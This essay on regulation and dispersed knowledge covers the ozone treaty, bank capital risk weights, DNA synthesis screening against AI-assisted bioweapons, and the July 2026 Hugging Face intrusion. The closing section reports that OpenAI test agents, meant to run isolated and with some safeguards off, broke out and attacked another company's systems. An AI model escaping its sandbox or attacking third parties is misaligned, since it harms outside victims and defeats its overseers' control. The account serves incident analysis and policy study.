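The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up and absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them convenient to use but also lets them circulate for decades and drift upwards intact. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that ultraviolet light in the upper stratosphere breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom destroys ozone repeatedly because the reaction does not use it up. Chemists proposed this mechanism in 1974, more than ten years before anybody reported the damage over Antarctica.

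In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station thinned sharply every spring, and satellites showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. Before 1979, scientists had never observed an ozone value below 220 Dobson units. The lowest reading over Antarctica was 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985.

Hayek would have called this scientific knowledge. Chlorine behaves the same way above every country, so a few hundred specialists could establish the facts without knowing how any particular cold store was run. But the knowledge was incomplete when governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987. Scientists still disagreed about why the hole formed over Antarctica, and research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would tie it to chlorine. The negotiators met Wildavsky's conditions only in part,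 because they knew what the harm was and that cutting CFCs would reduce it, but not how large a cut was necessary. They began with modest cuts and arranged to revise them.

### How the cap worked

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits how much of these chemicals each country may produce and consume. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, the largest being the American firm DuPont, but an enormous number of businesses used them to chill food, blow foam, clean circuit boards and fill spray cans. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus its imports minus its exports, so governments don't have to track all those users. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90, which its government can calculate from factory and port records. The small number of producers mattered mainly because officials could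 count their output. This is a less demanding use of concentration than the concentration reply makes, because officials did not need to learn everything the producers knew.

The limit applies to a weighted total. Each chemical has a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the ozone that one tonne of it destroys with the ozone that one tonne of CFC-11 destroys:

weighted total = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

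CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113, which electronics makers used as a cleaning fluid, has a weight of 0.8. A country that gave up 80 tonnes of CFC-11 could keep 100 tonnes of CFC-113 without exceeding its limit. Countries could choose which chemicals to keep within each group on the treaty's lists.

Countries can also transfer part of their permitted production to one another to save money or to cover a shortage after a plant closes. The treaty's term for this is "industrial rationalization". The United States gave its own producers and importers tradable allowances. Weitzman had recommended this combination of a fixed total and trading.

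The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at their 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. As the scientific case grew stronger and substitutes appeared, governments replaced these steps with faster ones. Developed countries had to cut consumption to 25 per cent in 1994 and to zero from January 1996, while developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero.

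The ban has exceptions. The current text, published by UNEP (the UN's environment programme), lets governments permit production for uses they agree are essential. An earlier version, in a compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission (an American agency), limited this to essential uses with no adequate alternative. Asthma inhalers were the best-known case. The procedure gave governments local knowledge they could not easily have found themselves, because anyone who truly needed CFCs had a strong reason to come forward and explain why.

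Panels of experts review the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years, and governments use their findings when they revise the limits. The technical committees included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, so news of a substitute that worked in one factory could reach both the negotiators and other factories. This was especially useful because the treaty did not prescribe substitutes. Some electronics makers, for example, found a way to solder circuit boards that left nothing to clean off, so they no longer needed a cleaning fluid. An official looking for another fluid to replace CFC-113 might have missed this option.

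Leaving the choice of substitutes to industry also had a drawback. Many refrigerator and air-conditioner makers turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A limit on ozone damage gave them no reason to avoid HFCs. In 2016, governments added the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to reduce HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Full compliance could prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100. The original rule worked as intended but encouraged another harm, which other rules then had to address.

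### Recovery, and the CFC-11 that should not have existed

KT Press reports that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. The ozone layer will take much longer to recover, because CFCs already in the air last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Scientists have since finished the executive summary of the next assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the full report. In November, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) put recovery of the Antarctic hole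 in the 2070s.

The ozone layer is on track for long-term recovery, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), even though the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The article attributes the hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around Antarctica. At its largest, the hole measured 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, a scientist who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals the treaty restricts were still as abundant in the air as in 2000.

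The clearest breach of the treaty came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly since about 2012. Countries had been reporting almost no production of the gas, which was once a common ingredient of insulating foam. CFC-11 survives in the air for about half a century, so without new emissions the amount should fall by about 2 per cent a year, or somewhat less while old foam continues to leak. The leaks were too small to explain the slowdown, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Later measurements traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China.

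In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, an environmental advocate who had raised the matter with the treaty's managers said that the offenders had cooperated without admitting guilt and that the measurements were back where they should be. An unknown amount of the illegal CFC-11 remains in foam and will escape over many years.

The treaty's officials could discover the cheating without an informant in every foam factory, because winds mix the air and a modest number of measuring stations can therefore detect unreported production. Identifying the workshops still took people on the ground, and about six years passed between the first rise in emissions and the public report. That delay was tolerable because ozone loss builds up gradually. Atmospheric measurements still show discrepancies. KT Press reports that countries' figures for HFC-23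 emissions do not match estimates from the atmosphere.

### Risk weights

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed from depositors and others. The rest is capital, which belongs to the bank's owners. When loans go bad, the owners lose first, and the bank is insolvent once its losses exceed its capital. Regulators therefore require banks to fund some minimum share of their assets with capital.

If that share were the same for every asset, a bank could keep its required capital unchanged while replacing safe loans with riskier ones that paid more. The Basel Accord of 1988, which takes its name from the Swiss city where the regulators met, addressed this with risk weights. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a percentage that represented its danger, and it needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the result:

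required capital = value of asset × risk weight × 8%

An ordinary business loan had a weight of 100 per cent, and a home mortgage usually had a weight of 50 per cent. In November 2001, American regulators adopted the Recourse Rule, which took effect on 1 January 2002. It reduced the weight to 20 per cent for mortgage-backed securities from private issuers if a rating agency had rated them AAA or AA, its two highest grades. Such a security gives its holder a share of the payments on hundreds or thousands of mortgages. The issuer divides those payments into layers, and the top layer loses money only after defaults have wiped out the layers below it.

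| $100 of this asset | Risk weight | Capital required | Assets that $8 of capital supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan | 100% | $8.00 | $100 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 | $200 |
| AAA or AA mortgage security, from 2002 | 20% | $1.60 | $500 |

City AM's *How a secret rule caused the crisis* gives $2 instead of $1.60 for the last of these, probably because American regulators considered a bank "well capitalised" only if it held 10 per cent, and 10 per cent of $20 (the security's 20 per cent weight applied to $100) is $2. At either rate, the security required a fifth as much capital as a business loan. American banks also had to satisfy a separate limit on total borrowing, so they could not hold only these securities and keep just $1.60 of capital per $100.

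The rule gave banks a reason to swap mortgages for mortgage securities. A bank with $100 of mortgages needed $4 of capital. If it sold them to an issuer and bought $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, it needed only $1.60 and could use the other $2.40 to support more lending. The swap reduced the bank's exposure to defaults by its own borrowers, but a nationwide fall in house prices could still hurt it. A loss of 1.6 per cent on the securities would use up all the capital that the rule required against them.

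### Friedman and Kraus's thesis

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Wladimir Kraus think this rule may have done more than any other factor to cause the crisis. *The Worst Regulation in History?*, written for the rule's tenth anniversary, reports that American banks acquired nearly a quarter of the world's subprime mortgage securities, which are backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit, in the five years after the rule took effect. Banks ended up with proportionally three times as many mortgage securities as other investors. Because the rule applied only to banks, Friedman and Kraus infer that it caused this difference.

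Friedman and Kraus call the rule "perfectly reasonable" for its time and doubt that the regulators, given what they knew, could have written a better one. American banks had often suffered when house prices fell in one region, and a security backed by mortgages from many regions seemed to solve that problem. Contracts also protected the top layers of these securities against the first losses. Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, later told the official inquiry into the crisis that regulators had not understood the risks, and neither had most investors.

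On this account, the mistake did so much harm because all the banks were subject to the same rule. Investors make mistakes too, but different investors tend to make different ones. Suppose ten banks each have a 10 per cent chance of badly misjudging an asset and failing as a result. If they judge independently, one bank fails on average, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all follow an official estimate with only a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the average number of failures falls to 0.5, but the chance that all ten fail rises to one in twenty. A regulator can therefore be a better judge than any single bank and still make a general collapse much more likely.

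Real banks were never that independent. They read the same credit ratings and used similar models before the rule existed, and Friedman and Kraus agree that herd behaviour is always a danger in markets. So the rule can only have made banks more similar than they already were. Friedman and Kraus's figure of three times as many securities is evidence that it added a good deal, but part of the gap may exist because large banks also created mortgage securities and could be left holding unsold ones.

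In *Engineering the Financial Crisis*, Friedman and Kraus add a second uniform rule to the explanation. Accounting regulations required banks to cut back lending if the market value of their securities fell, even if the fall was temporary. Many banks held the same securities, so when prices dropped in 2007 and 2008, they had to cut lending at the same time.

Friedman and Kraus also see the pattern in Europe, but their case there is weaker. They argue that the Basel II accord of 2004 gave banks outside the United States the same incentive to buy mortgage securities. But the European Union did not begin to apply Basel II until 2007, when banks had already done much of the buying, so European banks must have had other reasons as well. They also blame European capital rules, which required no capital against government bonds, for steering banks into the sovereign debt that endangered them after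 2009. This basic charge fits the facts, although the 1988 accord had already given the bonds of rich countries a risk weight of zero.

### Did the banks know?

A rival account holds that banks knowingly exploited the rules. *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis*, a research summary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market centre at George Mason University, describes the 2001 rule as a possible case of regulatory arbitrage. This is when a firm rearranges its business to lighten a legal requirement without reducing the danger the requirement addresses. The swap of mortgages for securities fits that description.

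The main evidence for this account is where the risk ended up. Defenders of mortgage securities said the securities spread risk from banks to investors around the world. But about 30 per cent of all AAA-rated asset-backed securities stayed in the banking system, or about 50 per cent including those held by separate companies that banks had set up for the purpose and promised to support. Moving assets to these companies did not rid the banks of the risk, but banks had a strong reason to do it because they could then hold less capital.

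*How Perverted Incentives Caused the Financial Crisis* also rejects the popular story that the crisis was a "perfect storm of private and public mistakes", and blames perverted incentives instead. If creditors expect a government to rescue a large bank, they will lend to it at low interest rates however it invests, and its owners and executives keep the profits in good years without bearing all the losses in bad ones. A bank could then buy securities it knew were riskier than their ratings and still be acting in its own interest.

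An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argues that executives and regulators made honest mistakes, with executives trusting their methods of managing risk too much and regulators trusting their own safeguards too much. If executives had deliberately pushed risks onto others, the essay argues, their own firms should have survived. Instead, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took enormous losses, which the essay treats as a sign of self-deception. The losses are fairly strong evidence that executives did not foresee the crash. They are weaker evidence against the idea that executives took a gamble whose odds they roughly understood, because executives can collect large bonuses for years before a gamble fails.

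Both accounts could be true of different people in the same bank. A department that moved assets to save capital surely knew it was doing so, while the bank's chief executive may still have believed that AAA securities were safe. There is better evidence that banks sought lower capital requirements, as Friedman and Kraus say the rule encouraged them to do, than that they knew how dangerous the securities were.

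The concentration reply faces a different problem depending on which account is right. If nearly everyone was mistaken about house prices, regulators could have questioned every large bank and received the same wrong answer from each. If the banks knew better, they were making money from the regulators' ignorance and had a strong reason to keep quiet. Someone defending the concentration reply has to explain why neither problem would arise with AI developers.

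The two accounts are also compatible. A bank can profit from a risk weight only where the weight differs from the true risk. Suppose a security needs $5 of capital to cover its risk, but the rule requires only $1.60. A bank that believes the rule will buy some because the low requirement makes the security cheap to hold. A bank that knows the true risk and expects to be rescued has a reason to buy even more. So even if banks exploited the rule knowingly, the regulators' estimate was still wrong, and the banks had another reason to act on the error.

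### Weighting a chemical and weighting a loan

The treaty and the bank rule both depended on numbers that officials chose, but the treaty's numbers describe physical properties. In 1995 governments changed the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. The earlier number had been a little too high, but farmers' response to it could not change how much ozone a tonne of methyl bromide destroys. The risk of a mortgage security depends on house prices, on how carefully lenders choose borrowers and on how many banks own similar securities. By making the securities attractive, the rule changed how many banks owned them, and it may also have affected house prices and lenders' care. A weight of 20 per cent could therefore have been about right in 2001 and badly wrong by 2007, partly because banks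 had responded to it.

The treaty's weights also mattered less as the limit fell, because once a country's limit is zero, it makes no difference whether a chemical's weight is 0.6 or 0.7. Banking regulators could not reduce risk to zero, because society wants banks to keep lending, which involves taking risks. They wanted to discourage the wrong risks without discouraging the rest, so they had to rank mortgages, business loans and securities against one another. That is close to the planner's job of giving every resource a number, which Hayek thought should be left to prices. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model, also depends on an official estimate of danger, but setting one does not require regulators to rank everything a company does.

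Where the treaty did rely on an estimate of danger, it made the same kind of error as the bank rule. Its limits do not cover ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials that factories convert into other products. According to the Swiss government, industry assumed during the negotiations that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that if emissions continue at their current share of production, about 3.6 per cent, they could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven.

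Negotiators had also expected the use of feedstocks to decline, but Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that it rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. For every 1,000 tonnes in use in 2000, the negotiators' two assumptions implied emissions of no more than 5 tonnes a year. By 2024 those 1,000 tonnes had become 2,630, and emissions of 3.6 per cent came to about 95 tonnes. Every country had the same exemption, so the error affected factories everywhere, just as a mistaken risk weight affected every bank.

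The consequences were much milder because the treaty had banned nearly everything else, and the ozone layer is still recovering. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the date at which ozone-destroying chemicals should fall back to their pre-1980 level slipped from 2049 to 2066 between the 2006 and 2022 assessments. It attributes the change partly to leaks from feedstocks and old equipment and partly to better calculations of how long the chemicals last.

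Friedman and Kraus would say that any rule makes those who obey it more alike. The treaty did, since it made every refrigerator maker give up the same chemicals. But a ban leaves other options open, and companies could replace CFCs in many ways. The capital rule made one option cheaper than the rest, so banks that wanted to save capital moved towards the same assets. The difference is one of degree, since many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs. Still, the danger Friedman and Kraus describe is much greater when a rule rewards what officials believe to be safe than when it forbids something they know to be harmful.

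Atmospheric scientists discovered both the illegal CFC-11 and the feedstock leaks by measuring the air, so their findings did not depend on what governments reported. Bank supervisors, by contrast, relied heavily on capital ratios, which banks calculated with the official weights. If a weight was too low, a fragile bank appeared to have plenty of capital, and supervisors could not detect the mistake from the ratio. The error became obvious only when the securities lost value in 2007, and by then banks across the system owned them.

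## Preventing AI-assisted biological weapons

No amount of engineered disease is desirable, whereas society wants banks to take some risks. The fear is that an AI model will help someone make and release a pathogen that kills a very large number of people. Developers and governments have defined this catastrophe in advance more often than any other AI catastrophe, so it should be a favourable case for the scope reply. The concentration reply also looks promising, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

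### How developers define the failure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report what they tested in a new model and what they found. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, rated the product "High" in biology and chemistry. A model gets this rating if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the rating and the safeguards that go with it as a precaution.

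Anthropic's system cards of June and September 2026 use two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which might do far more damage. In the June card, which covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". "Uplift" means how much better people do with a model than without one. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

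These definitions are specific enough for the scope reply, since they specify the kind of weapon and the kind of person the model would be helping. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder, because the help it gives depends on what the user already knows and how well they phrase their questions. A tonne of methyl bromide, by contrast, destroys the same amount of ozone whoever releases it. There is no instrument for measuring "significant" help, so the company that wrote the threshold also has to judge whether its own product has crossed it.

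### Who knows what

The knowledge needed to prevent an attack is spread across several groups. Biologists know which agents are dangerous, and this is scientific knowledge in Hayek's sense because it is the same in every laboratory. Developers know what a model will tell a user, because they test it before release and can examine conversations afterwards. Companies that make DNA to order know who is buying what. One may know that a customer is a university laboratory that has placed similar orders for ten years. This is the same sort of knowledge as the shipper's knowledge of an empty hold.

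None of these groups can do much alone. An engineer needs a virologist to say which answers about viruses are dangerous, and a DNA company needs a list of dangerous sequences to check its orders against. The concentration reply is therefore too simple here. But the groups are small, and they can write down most of what they know and send it to others. An authority could collect much of this knowledge, but not the purpose of a DNA order, which often only the customer knows.

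Developers try to stop the model from helping by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block suspicious ones. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. If a company publishes a model's internal numbers so that anyone can run it, users can remove the safeguards. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that Chinese companies release more of their models this way, which makes safeguards inside the model a weaker control in China.

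The other main control is screening DNA synthesis orders. A customer sends a DNA company a genetic sequence as text, and the company returns the physical molecule. Before filling the order, a company that screens compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks for anything suspicious about the customer. This process is the same whether the customer got the sequence from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

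ChinaTalk points out that a screening system can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap. This resembles Weitzman's case in which marginal damage rises steeply, so requiring all orders to be screened makes more sense than charging a fee on unscreened ones.

### The law on screening in late 2026

Many large DNA companies were already screening voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal funds for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

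To qualify, a supplier must check its customers' identities, screen orders with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences to flag, and test the software by trying to get past it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

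The policy divides the work roughly by who knows what. NIST handles the scientific knowledge and suppliers deal with their own customers, so officials do not have to understand what each of thousands of laboratories is working on. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that a purchase spread across several suppliers could escape notice, since each sees only its own orders. A supplier cannot learn from market prices what its customer has bought from competitors, but federal authorities such as the FBI will receive reports of flagged orders from all certified suppliers and can compare them.

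The policy's largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from anyone. NTI adds that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip it. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a screening law that would cover the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, partly attributes the issue's political momentum to this support, but lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, as a risk.

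Two bills in the U.S. Congress would go further. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Even if one passes, customers could take their orders abroad, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to American buyers.

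Any list of dangerous sequences is also limited to the dangers biologists know about, and better coverage won't change that. An earlier federal standard was due to change on 13 October to require suppliers to catch sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to something on a list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. The task is also scientifically difficult. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called it a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous.

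This is the same division Anthropic makes between CB-1 and CB-2. The scope reply's third premise holds well for known weapons, since experts can collect the knowledge of what to block, but part of that knowledge does not exist yet for novel weapons. Novel weapons are not a remote prospect. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published the genomes of 16 working AI-designed viruses in August 2026. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the work could lead to new treatments.

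### Rules on DNA or rules on AI

If screening can stop an attacker whichever AI model he used, perhaps the government should regulate DNA synthesis and leave AI alone. Stout's general argument partly supports this. He argues that risk comes from particular capabilities and the conditions under which people can access them, since a model's mere existence harms nobody. He objects to having licensed verifiers assess whole AI systems and reassess them after every change. He fears that the verifiers would depend on the companies that pay them, as credit-rating agencies did, and that continuous oversight would slow the spread of defensive tools.

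Screening DNA orders fits this argument very well. It requires no legal definition of AI and no compute threshold, and most of the burden falls on DNA synthesis companies. Officials also need to know far less than they would for a rule meant to make AI safe in general, because they don't have to foresee the many ways a model might be useful or harmful.

But screening does not cover every route. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy applies only to newly sold benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use. If attackers can bypass the DNA companies, an authority also has to act at an earlier point, because acting only after the harm, as the law does with homicide, would mean waiting until an epidemic had happened. The model is one of the few places where an authority can act earlier.

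Stout's own suggestions also depend on the developers. He thinks providers might monitor access to the most sensitive capabilities, detect unusual patterns of use, and check the identity of certain customers, as banks do. Finding out which models have those capabilities requires testing each new frontier model, including those that turn out to be harmless. But a government could require developers to test only for help with biological weapons, without gaining any say over how a model writes poetry or reviews job applications. Stout's strong case against general oversight of AI is therefore much weaker against such a test for the most capable models.

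Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. Wildavsky would have approved of such general resources, which would also help against novel weapons that a list cannot cover. But people would die while a vaccine was being developed and distributed.

### What happened when novices tried

How strict the rules on models should be depends on how much the models help people make biological weapons, which is hard to measure because laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, observes that people without training in biology often lack skill more than information. Developers mostly test models with written questions, on which the best models now outscore many experts. A high score shows that a model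 can answer correctly, but a beginner would still have to do the laboratory work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, a randomised trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Without being taught the techniques, they attempted tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The organisers assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

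The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The one-person difference is no evidence that models make novices worse, and because so few people succeeded in either group, it is only weak evidence that models do not help. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

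They therefore ran a further analysis, not planned in advance, that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that a novice with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as one with the internet alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices can complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 would complete it with a model, with an interval from 15 to 52. Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

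Experts had expected the models to have a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was 12 per cent completion without models and 27 per cent with them. The forecast was wrong for both groups, even though the question was narrow and the experts were well chosen.

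Only some of the evidence suggests that tacit knowledge protects the public. Both groups said that YouTube helped them more than any single model, probably because a video shows what hands should do. But participants did better than the researchers expected at growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, and more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. In another task, choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models often supplied wrong information. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, which found that models frequently gave incorrect advice.

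This difference matters for prevention because a more knowledgeable model can stop making mistakes about DNA but can't give its user manual skill. To the extent that bad advice held participants back, later models may already have removed the obstacle. The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced several times by late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials, the step at which screening applies. It tested beginners, and a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill might gain more.

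A developer could repeat the experiment with each new model. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier developer and comparable to the cost of building a good written test. Time is the greater obstacle, because the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR expects later trials to be faster. Until then, a regulator who asks developers how much their newest model would help a novice in a laboratory will get an informed guess. The concentration reply depends on developers knowing the answer, and they mostly don't know the answer to this question.

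How much this ignorance matters depends on how much the control disrupts legitimate work. Screening DNA orders delays a few legitimate ones, and it would be worth doing whether models multiplied a novice's chances by 2.6 or did not change them at all, because people could misuse DNA before chatbots existed. Blocking models from answering advanced biology questions would also hamper people looking for treatments. A regulator would need a much better estimate of the danger than anybody has to justify blocking those answers.

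### A flaw too dangerous to publish

People can learn from one another's errors, as Wildavsky wanted, only if they share what they find. But in biology, an attacker can learn about a weakness from a published account before defenders have fixed it.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign the genetic code for a known toxin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent the results to four DNA companies and that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

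The team kept the finding confidential and worked with DNA companies and makers of screening software to fix the problem. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, tested the software against them and developed patches. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) described the flaw in Science in October 2025, two years after the workshop and after suppliers had received the patches. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the patched software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. It also notes that nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality, because they existed only as computer predictions. Even after publication, the team released its most sensitive data only to researchers approved by an independent biosecurity organisation.

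A critic of central planning could fairly cite this success as partial support. Researchers at a private company found the flaw, and no agency had told them to look for it. The patch also spread the benefit of a few people's knowledge, somewhat like the price in Hayek's tin example, since a DNA company can install an update without knowing which weakness it fixes.

But a price gathers information from everyone who buys and sells, while a small group wrote the patch in private. Outsiders could not check it for mistakes, and a supplier outside the group had no published paper from which to learn that it was exposed. Somebody also had to decide whom to trust with the secret. The industry's small size helped, because four companies can keep a secret that four thousand could not. The concentration reply leaves out this advantage, which does not depend on an authority learning what the companies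 know.

Some biosecurity funders want to keep part of the system obscure permanently. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which also helped to fund the laboratory trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and their screening always worked, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would be stopped four times out of five, while one who knew which suppliers did not screen would always get the order through.

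The same ambiguity makes it harder for honest customers to identify careless suppliers, which they might otherwise avoid. It also conflicts with the November policy, which requires federally funded laboratories to know which suppliers hold a certificate. A supplier without one may still screen every order, but its absence from the list is some evidence that it doesn't. A law covering every supplier would mostly remove this conflict within the United States.

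Secrecy thus leaves a few insiders to find the errors that outsiders would catch in an open field, and the new policy assigns much of that work to NIST. NTI notes that the agency's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Science that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and that nobody is sure it will get the money.

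## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what the developer knew and when

The concentration reply depends on developers being able to tell what their models have already done. This should be easier than predicting how much a new model would help a novice in a laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had detailed records of what the agents did, but it did not discover that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. By then, Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the break-in.

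### Two halves of an answer

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and the data for training and testing them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was a copy of a model that worked through a task in many steps. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure its models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

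Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and its staff shut the agents out. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of AI agents had run the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In fact, most of the agents were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

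OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alarm on 19 July alerted staff to unusual activity on OpenAI's network, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

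Each company had held part of the answer for days without knowing that the other had the rest. This is dispersed knowledge of the kind Hayek described, but it was not tacit, and the two companies worked out the answer within a day once they compared what they had. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July who had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could honestly have said it did not know, although its own computers held records that could identify the attackers.

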